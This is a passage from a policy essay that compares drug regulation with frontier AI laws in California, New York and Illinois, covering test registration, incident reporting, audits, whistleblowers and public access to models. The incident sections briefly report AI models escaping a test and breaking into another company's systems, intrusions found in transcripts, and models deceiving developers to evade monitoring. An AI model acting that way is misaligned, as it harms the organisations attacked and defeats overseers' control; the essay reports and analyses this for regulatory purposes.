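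Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The organisation responsible for a trial covered by the law must register it and post a summary of its results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website. The results are normally due within 12 months after researchers collect the last data on the main measure, and the FDA can seek fines if they are late. The law leaves out Phase 1 drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

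Compliance was poor at first. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time, 64% had reported at all, and the FDA had not fined anyone. More recently, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* cited a reporting rate of 77% for trials under federal mandates, compared with 46% in its own broader sample. It concluded that mandates seem to increase reporting even when nobody enforces the fines.

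Companies seeking approval have done better. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law applied. Results were on the government website for 10 of the 101 earlier trials and all 41 later ones. Before the law, 17 of 29 unsuccessful trials were unpublished or published with a misleading interpretation, compared with one of six afterwards. Six trials are too few to prove much, however, and the journals' own rule, which came in at about the same time, may also have contributed.

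*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the original comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that the share of negative trials that journals reported honestly had risen from 11% to 47%. But large gaps remained. The FDA had seven trials of one of these drugs, vilazodone, and journals published the two positive ones but none of the five negative ones.

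Drug companies have also been slow to finish the studies they promised to do after approval, so if an AI law let developers release a model now and report later, the reports might take a long time to arrive.

### Four duties, not one

People who call for "transparency" from AI companies often run together four separate duties.

The first duty would be to register a test before running it. A developer would record the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, which safeguards were on and what score would count as dangerous. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. A developer that ran it five times and reported only the most reassuring result would clear the model 83% of the time. With a register, readers could see all five runs. Developers run far too many informal tests to register each one, so the duty could apply only to tests they use to justify a release,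 much as American law exempts Phase 1 drug trials from registration.

Publishing results for customers, rivals and outside researchers is separate from giving the regulator the full data. The FDA knew about vilazodone's five negative trials when doctors couldn't read about them in journals. With AI, the reverse could happen if a developer published a long system card but the government never saw the transcripts behind it.

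Incident reporting covers harm and near misses, whether they happen during testing or after release. A drug maker has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious side effect that the label does not mention. It must report even if it is unsure that the drug caused it, because officials may see a pattern across cases that each look like a coincidence.

### What three states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

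The three laws share most of their definitions. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades control.

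When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

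New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain nearly the same duties. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
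| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company must file ownership and contact details to operate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the fines in the table apply only to large developers.

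The company filings in New York and Illinois identify the developer but do not cover its tests. A large developer must identify its main owners, name contacts and pay part of the cost of administering the law, and the state can fine it $1,000 a day for failing to file. A new office within New York's financial regulator can also write rules and may consider further reporting requirements.

All three laws require developers to publish summaries of their results and to report incidents. None requires developers to register tests in advance or give the state the full data. Illinois comes closest to full disclosure to the state because its auditors can see unredacted material, but the developer can redact the audit report before the state receives it.

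### The first year in California

Of the three laws, only SB 53 has its main duties in force, and the public has little evidence of what it has achieved. The state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027 and will be anonymised.

Before these laws, publication was voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that developers were inconsistent about what they put in their model cards, which resemble system cards, and about whether they published them. SB 53 made some publication compulsory, but companies that already include the required information in such documents need not write anything new, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Analysts for the California State Assembly pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Two developers could therefore both comply even if their tests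 for the same danger cannot be compared.

The most detailed defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report published in November. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and the government checks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, first set out this approach.

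Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its evaluation system and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They have inside knowledge of the subject, and some also have a stake in it because contributors and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

The American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar view in October. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Two institutions with different politics favour starting with disclosure, which suggests that a disclosure requirement could survive a change of government. Their agreement is not evidence that developers' reports have prevented any harm.

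### What counts as an incident?

The three states use almost identical definitions of a "critical safety incident", and they are narrow. A developer must report:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, as defined above
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

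Under the third item, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone was hurt. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills would have covered unauthorised access to the weights, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The change removed one of the most useful warnings a government could receive, since officials can do much more about a stolen model before anyone uses it.

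The incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, also fits the definition badly. Unless it injured someone or did catastrophic damage, it would count only under the fourth item. OpenAI could then dispute whether the models had deceived it and whether the test was designed to provoke their behavior. A drug maker with similar doubts would have to report first and investigate afterwards.

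According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), other companies then looked for similar incidents and soon found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Matias and Zhang also think that reports from frontier developers will miss a growing share of the danger. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might know no more about it than anyone else.

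Matias and Zhang therefore want independent incident reporting. The state laws make a small start by letting the public file reports, but officials have to review only those from developers. Officials could learn more by also taking reports from the companies that are attacked. These companies often have the best evidence and less reason to keep quiet about a developer's mistake.

A vague definition can cause as much under-reporting as a narrow one. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, under the EU's reporting duty, perhaps partly because the duty's scope was unclear. A better rule would list events that a developer can recognise within hours, such as any unauthorised access to weights or any action a model takes on an outside system without its operators'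 permission. Officials could then decide which were serious.

### Trade secrets and help for attackers

Developers have good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed evaluation might reveal how a company trained its model. A list of the requests that got past a safeguard would show criminals how to get past it.

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records requests, and the states must limit which officials can read the summaries.

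Confidential filing could be stricter, as it is for drugs. A drug company gives the FDA its full application, including manufacturing secrets. The agency later publishes its own reviews of the drugs it approves, with the secrets removed, and Turner used these reviews to find the missing trials. Under the state AI laws, the developer makes the redactions and does not have to send the state the original. A company could black out an embarrassing result along with a dangerous one, and officials might have to go to court to find out.

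If the regulator received everything, it could publish the conclusion of a dangerous test and withhold the method. The public might learn, for example, that a model doubled the number of beginners who completed a stand-in task, without learning what the task was or how the model helped. The regulator would need staff who could understand its files, and strong security because spies and criminals would want them.

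However, confidentiality prevents anyone outside the office from pointing out its mistakes. California's legislators originally wanted developers to publish their assessments of internal use, but late amendments listed by the California Legislature replaced publication with confidential summaries for the state. Outside researchers now have no legal right to see assessments of models that companies use only internally, and those models may be the most powerful.

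### Would developers test less?

A company that must publish whatever its tests find may decide not to run them. SB 53 gives this worry some basis, because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk but leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer's own framework. Since a developer can be fined for not following its framework, a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise fewer tests.

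Incident deadlines create a similar incentive not to look for problems. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Anthropic found three of the intrusions by its models by searching its transcripts; a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to delay reporting by avoiding a formal conclusion, but developers can still avoid looking.

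Greater openness evidently did not stop drug companies from testing. The 12 older antidepressants in Turner's research averaged about six trials each, while the four newer ones averaged between seven and eight, and the typical newer trial was three times as large. But those companies needed the trials to win approval, and as Carpenter and Ezell argue, the regulator's veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would. An AI developer under a pure disclosure law would not have that reason to test.

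Legislators could deal with this by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that a company could not avoid bad news by skipping them. They could also require regular searches of transcripts for incidents, and impose a much larger fine for failing to search than for anything a search turned up. In a related arrangement, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and safety experts can use the reports to see where accidents may happen next.

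### Who checks the paperwork?

Even compulsory reports can be unreliable. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined Phase 3 trials published in leading journals in 2016 and 2017. For 74% of them, the results on the government website differed from those in the article in at least one way. Many of these discrepancies may have been minor, but nobody had corrected them.

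Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that managing catastrophic risk takes "verified compliance", whereas SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This criticism is slightly unfair, since the law also requires summaries of results and punishes false ones. But developers are fined for a false summary only if someone finds out, and SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections.

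The fines are also small. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, and negligible for the leading companies. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million shortly before the bill passed. A company might still care about bad publicity, or about a false statement being used against it in a lawsuit.

Independent audits could make the reports more trustworthy. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but the final law does not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators also removed an audit requirement. Illinois kept one, so from 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own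 framework.

The Illinois auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, but may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, take no copies and keep it confidential. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version of the report.

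These rules would help an auditor catch a developer whose published results differ from its records. They would do less about a developer with a weak framework, because the auditor judges only whether the company followed it. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again the following year.

Using assessors with other sources of income would remove that dependence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for federal reviews of AI models. These centres have agreements with the government that restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and would not need a developer's money. States could copy the idea by having their own offices choose the auditors and bill the developers.

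If Congress passed a law such as the FRONTIER Act, developers might not have to satisfy each state separately. All three state laws let developers meet certain duties by following federal standards that are at least roughly equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Illinois accepts those standards only if they also include equivalent audits.

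### Evaluators, employees and the OpenAI dismissals

An auditor who reads a developer's records can learn whether it reported its tests accurately, but an independent evaluator who can use the model may find something those tests missed. California requires a developer to explain its approach to using outside evaluators and to disclose how much they were involved, but doesn't require it to use any. New York and Illinois have the same rule, and evaluators have no legal right to test a model before release in any of the three states.

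Evaluators therefore work on terms that the developer sets, and much of what they learn comes from its staff. A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain those employees' position can be. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

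The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A developer has to be able to punish employees who mishandle secrets, or it cannot safely let many people work with its models. But if employees can lose their jobs over a conversation with an evaluator, they will say less, and the evaluator may not know what it has missed.

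Whistleblower law offers only partial protection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

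The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to the employee's superiors, and to colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not mention outside evaluators. Even if Korbak's account is accurate, this part of SB 53 would probably not protect what an employee told METR, though other laws might. Late amendments also removed contractors from the bill's protection, and the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

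Illinois has left a similar gap. Its auditors can demand documents, but they are not on the list of people employees can safely tell about a danger. Legislators could add auditors and evaluators who have agreed to keep the information confidential. A developer could still discipline an employee for giving an evaluator secrets unrelated to safety, but not for honestly answering a question about a model's risks.

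## Should developers owe the public broad or affordable access?

A model could pass every safety test and still be too expensive for most people, or be available only to customers its developer chose. Medicine has no close precedent for a duty to supply the public, because drug companies seldom have to sell to anyone. Governments make medicines affordable mainly by letting other firms copy them or by helping to pay for them. They do this under patent, trade and insurance law, while the FDA decides whether a drug works and is safe enough to sell.

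### How medicines become affordable

A patent lets a drug company stop others from selling its invention for 20 years from the date it applies. After that, other firms can sell generic copies. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, an American generic maker can rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the drug is safe and effective instead of repeating the original trials. It must show that its version has the same active ingredient and reaches the blood at the same rate and in the same amount. An FDA study in 2019 found that prices averaged 39% below the brand's with one generic on sale, and more than 95% below with six or more.

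Large buyers can negotiate a drug's price while its patent lasts. Since January 2026 Medicare, the American health programme for older people, has paid negotiated prices for ten expensive drugs. A company that refuses to negotiate faces a heavy tax on the drug's sales unless it withdraws its products from Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Many companies also use tiered pricing, charging less in poor countries than in rich ones, and donors may cover part of the remaining cost.

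A government can also override a patent. Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, allows governments to grant a compulsory licence, which lets another firm make a patented drug without the owner's consent. The firm must normally try to reach a deal with the owner first, and the owner still gets paid. Governments can waive the negotiation in national emergencies and "other circumstances of extreme urgency", under a clause that Li and Guo discuss in *Compulsory licensing of pharmaceuticals during public health crisis*.

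India granted a compulsory licence in 2012 for Nexavar, a drug for kidney and liver cancer. Bayer, which owned the patent, charged about 280,000 rupees (roughly $5,500) for a month's treatment, and the patent office found that the drug was reaching little more than 2% of the patients who needed it. The licence let an Indian firm, Natco, sell a generic version for no more than 8,880 rupees a month, about 97% less, and required it to pay Bayer a 6% royalty.

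Natco still needed approval from India's drug regulator, because a compulsory licence removes only the patent barrier. Loyola University Chicago's *No One Should Wait for Permission to Stay Alive* describes how approval can be delayed in Europe, where a generic maker may have to wait years before regulators will rely on the original company's trial data.

Compulsory licences are most useful to countries with their own drug factories. TRIPS has a procedure for exporting drugs to countries without factories, but Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) argue that it has failed and that countries can use it effectively only by buying together. During the COVID-19 pandemic, efforts to widen supply relied mainly on voluntary measures by drug companies, and rich countries got vaccines first, according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025).

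Voluntary licensing can work on a large scale. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body founded in 2010, persuades patent holders to let it license their drugs to several generic makers, which then compete to sell them in an agreed list of countries. The patent holders receive little or no royalty but keep their markets in rich countries. According to CERDI (2026), a French research centre, the generic makers supplied 62 billion doses under these licences from 2020 to 2025. However, the agreed lists often leave out middle-income countries.

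Two American rules resemble access duties but are weaker. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, an agency that helped fund an invention can "march in" and make the patent owner license it to others, for example to meet a health need. The National Institutes of Health has repeatedly refused petitions to use this power against high drug prices. Gravely ill patients who have run out of approved treatments can also ask for a drug still in trials, through the FDA's "expanded access" programme or the Right to Try Act of 2018, but the company may refuse in either case.

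### Who wants access duties for AI?

Few proposals for AI draw on any of this. The most detailed one, Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), adapts the Communications Act of 1934, which regulates telephone companies. The paper proposes a law against "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by companies that sell access to foundation models. Similar customers would get similar prices, speed and reliability, even if they competed with the model's developer. The proposal's other precedents include railways, banks and medieval English inns.

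Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose access to some Claude models in five days. An Anthropic co-founder explained that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

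Ramzanali and Rajan leave developers free to set their own prices, but they cite two writers, Matt Huber and Holly Buck, who would regulate large AI systems as utilities and require reasonable rates.

*Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring every developer of a frontier model to also publish a small open-weight version, between 0.5% and 5% of its size, within three months of release. The paper estimates the cost at under $100,000 for a model with 8 billion parameters. It cites a drug law as precedent, the Hatch-Waxman Act, which it says makes companies disclose formulas and trial results so that other manufacturers can make generic versions.

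The comparison is loose. The Act lets the FDA reuse its earlier conclusions without making the company hand its trial data to competitors. A generic drug can also replace the brand-name drug, whereas Upadhyay and colleagues want a small model too weak to compete with the original. The small model is meant for safety research. Outsiders would develop fixes on it, and the developer would apply them to the large model. In the experiments Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers moved such fixes between models that differed in size by at most about eightfold. The proposal would need fixes to carry over to models 20 to 200 times larger.

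Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries rely on persuasion or public money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) considers sharing computing power and data, widening access to models, and sharing profits. It cites Gavi, which subsidises vaccines for poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. But it also cites Netflix and Microsoft, which charge different prices in different countries because this is profitable.

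Under the Windfall Clause, a profit-sharing proposal, AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable share of the world's economic output. A company might agree to this while such profits seem unlikely, but the promise would have to remain binding if they arrived. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap in 2025 as it sought more investment. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) instead recommends a tax on the use of AI, which would not depend on a company's goodwill.

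Governments could also provide access themselves. The United States, Britain and the European Union already fund computing power for researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and proposes that the United States and its allies jointly train a frontier model. People in member countries could use it through a central service or through licensed local providers. The proposal's precedents include nuclear agreements.

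Medicine appears most often in proposals about health software. *Building the AI Commons* (Reid, 2026) proposes ranking technology companies on their health AI, following an index that ranks drug companies on access to medicines. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) announces a joint effort to make health AI work for the patients who most need it. Neither the ranking nor the joint effort would require a frontier developer to serve anyone.

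Compulsory licences are discussed in AI policy mainly as a way to give AI developers access to other people's work, rather than to give the public access to AI. ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* presents them as a way for start-ups to get training data that only the largest companies can now afford. India has proposed a similar scheme, but Stephens warns in *India's Proposed Compulsory Licensing Scheme for AI Training* that it could be the worst of all worlds.

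A compulsory licence for a frontier model would also need a different legal basis from one for a drug. A drug patent describes the invention publicly, so a government only has to permit others to use it. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can treat them as a trade secret, and a licence to its patents would not give anyone a copy of the weights. Gurgula and McDonagh's *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* finds that British law allows compulsory licences for patents but has no equivalent for trade secrets.

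In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the broadest moral argument for access, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They recall the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The family hid the design for more than three generations to protect their business, while women and babies died in births that forceps could have made safer. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their claim partly on human rights. They argue that if a technology is the only way to save lives in an epidemic, for example, the need for it can override the owner's right to exclusive control.

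They concede that AI is not yet important enough for this argument to cover most of its uses, and that the argument weakens once people's basic needs are met. They also ask whether the duty falls on a technology's makers or on states. In medicine it has fallen mostly on states, which negotiate prices, subsidise patients and override patents. Someone could therefore accept the moral argument and still prefer taxes and public subsidies to a duty on developers.

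### What would count as compliance?

"Access" can mean a low price, non-discriminatory supply, availability across countries or permission to modify the model. A developer could provide any one of these without the others, and each would need its own test.

| Duty | What a regulator could check | How a developer could comply in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | The cost of completing a standard set of tasks, compared with a ceiling or with local incomes | Keep the price but cut the speed, quality or usage limit |
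| Non-discriminatory supply | Published terms, and records of speed, outages and refusals for similar customers | Write terms that only favoured customers can meet |
| Availability across countries | Where people can sign up, pay and get good service in their own language | Open the service without local payment methods or languages |
| Permission to modify | Whether outsiders can download the weights and may legally change and share them | Publish the weights under a licence that forbids most uses |

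Price is harder to regulate for a model than for a pill because developers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text, and two models with the same price per token can need very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. Dennis and colleagues calculated that processing a million tokens and producing another million with one of Anthropic's leading models cost about $18 in early 2025, or about 9% of average monthly income per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. The same usage of Claude Mythos 5.2 costs at least $48 at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and only organisations that Anthropic allows can buy it.

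Consumer subscriptions had a similar problem. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and Dennis and colleagues noted that no leading developer varied its prices with local incomes. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, launched in India in August 2025 for less than $5 a month. It had lower limits than ChatGPT Plus, so a rule that covered only price would leave part of the gap in access between rich and poor customers.

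A duty to supply customers without discrimination is hard to apply because someone must decide which customers are alike. Ramzanali and Rajan would let developers sell different levels of service at different prices, provided they published their prices and their reasons for refusing customers. A start-up could then compare its treatment with the published policy. But Anthropic could argue that a company about to join its main rival is not in the same position as other customers. To prevent this argument, the draft covers customers whatever their ties to the developer, but a court would have to decide how far that coverage extends.

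A developer could fulfil a duty to serve other countries only if its own government allowed it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to foreigners in the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic blocked all access to be sure of complying, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use access to AI to pressure countries that come to depend on it. Locally run models would reduce that risk.

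The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open software, has the clearest test for permission to modify. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) explains that the Initiative's definition of open-source AI sets conditions for studying, using, modifying and sharing a system. Few models meet this definition. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) examined 45 health models commonly called open and found that only 15 had both an approved open-source licence and unrestricted downloads. None met the full definition. Some developers write their own licences instead, but *Beyond Release* (2025) warns that these can be hard for users to understand and hard to enforce.

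### Danger, investment and free chatbots

Wide access can spread dangerous capabilities. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, each new customer could use it to attack a hospital. The four duties are not equally risky. A developer could still screen its customers under a price ceiling, and Ramzanali and Rajan's draft lets developers refuse sanctioned organisations and protect themselves against illegal activity. Letting users modify the model is much riskier, because a user with the weights can remove its safeguards through further training.

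Even a small open-weight model could have some of the large model's dangerous abilities, because its developer would train it to imitate the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before publication, but they do not explain what should happen if the small model failed. A regulator would need the power to waive the duty to publish in that case.

Price rules may also deter investment. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the standard case that temporary monopolies encourage companies to pay for risky research. *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, an article in The Conversation by an economist who studied the Medicines Patent Pool, reports that the pool widened access to generic HIV drugs in developing countries without weakening the incentive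 to innovate. That finding supports lower prices where companies expected little profit anyway, but it is weak evidence about a price ceiling in the United States or Europe, where drug companies and AI developers earn most of their money.

AI also costs more to supply than most pills. Once a company has developed a drug, another tablet may cost a few cents to make. An AI developer needs chips and electricity for every answer, and its capacity is limited. Anthropic gave limited capacity as one reason for cutting off Windsurf. If the law set a price below the cost of running the model, the developer would lose money on each customer and probably ration the service. A government that wanted cheap access for schools or poor countries would do better to pay the difference, as Gavi does for vaccines.

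A neutrality rule would interfere less with revenue, but the need for one is disputed. One investor estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025. Yet OpenAI's share had fallen from half to 27% in two years, so a customer that one developer mistreats may soon find a better model elsewhere. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a series of short monopolies can still ruin start-ups, which may not survive even a few months without the best model. The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI, as *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) acknowledges.

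Free services and open-weight models may already give most people the access that a duty on developers would provide. Dennis and colleagues found that the main chatbots were available in most countries, that prices per token were falling quickly and that the best open models were fairly close to the best closed ones. By contrast, the price of a patented drug may stay high for years.

Free services have usage limits, and the developer can lower those limits or close the service at any time. An open-weight model costs nothing to download, but someone has to pay for the computers that run it. About two billion people have no internet access, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out, and a duty on AI developers would not help them. The market seems to be widening access for ordinary uses such as translation or homework without a legal duty, but it has not widened access to the models that developers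 consider too dangerous to sell openly.

### When only chosen partners get the model

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from everyone else because attackers could use it to find and exploit software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose those where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, in most cases because it could affect more than 100 million people.

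That is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool. When a large software supplier repairs a flaw, all its customers benefit, including those without access to the model. But a regional hospital that runs its own unusual software gets no such help, and it may soon face attackers with similar tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the most advanced defensive tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access to its model.

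The choice of partners drew complaints about fairness. AIEONME's *The Glasswing Trilogy*, from a small publisher, objects that none of the 12 partners named at the launch came from the Global South and questions what right anyone has to decide which countries reach the AI frontier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, so outsiders have another reason to ask how it selects partners. Anthropic has described its criteria in general terms, but an organisation it rejects has no legal right to an explanation.

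Government selection would not necessarily be fairer. When the Commerce Department first eased its controls in June, it allowed access to Mythos 5 only for listed organisations and their employees, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Everyone else had to wait, regardless of how much they needed the model or how good their security was.

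If one law forbade a model's release and another required its developer to serve all customers, the developer could not obey both. The duty to provide access would therefore have to begin after approval and cover only what the regulator had approved. Anthropic already offers the same underlying model as two products. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 widely, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and reserves Claude Mythos 5.2 for organisations it has vetted. A regulator could apply an ordinary non-discrimination rule to Fable and a stricter one to Mythos, provided Fable's safeguards held.

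Drug law has dealt with a similar conflict over thalidomide. The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that only registered doctors and pharmacies handled it and patients took strict precautions against pregnancy. Its maker, Celgene, was later accused of using these restrictions to refuse samples to generic companies, which needed them to prove that their copies were equivalent. In 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which lets generic companies sue for samples on reasonable commercial terms. If a drug has such safety restrictions, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation, so the original maker no longer decides alone whether a competitor is safe to supply.

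An AI law could divide the decision in the same way. The regulator would set the security conditions for using a restricted model, and any organisation that met them could buy access on the same terms as the existing partners. The developer would have to give written reasons for a refusal, and the applicant could appeal to the regulator. If computing power ran short, the developer would serve customers in a published order of priority. The developer could still cut off a customer immediately if it saw signs of misuse, and justify the decision afterwards.

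This would be slow and expensive with hundreds of thousands of applicants, and a mistake could give a criminal a powerful weapon. Officials could start with organisations that run essential services and review the conditions every few months, loosening them as safeguards improved or similar models became available elsewhere. They would also need a faster route for emergencies. A doctor can phone the FDA for permission to use an unapproved drug when a patient may die before the paperwork is done. A hospital under cyberattack might need a restricted model just as urgently, and the law would have to specify whether the developer could still refuse, as a drug company can.

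## Would approval prevent more harm than it causes, and who would pay?

A regulator that decides whether a product may go on sale can mistakenly approve a harmful product, or delay or refuse a good one. Stricter rules usually reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. An FDA lawyer said that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia, according to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977). In 2006 the FDA did approve the drug for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer.

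### Which mistake people notice

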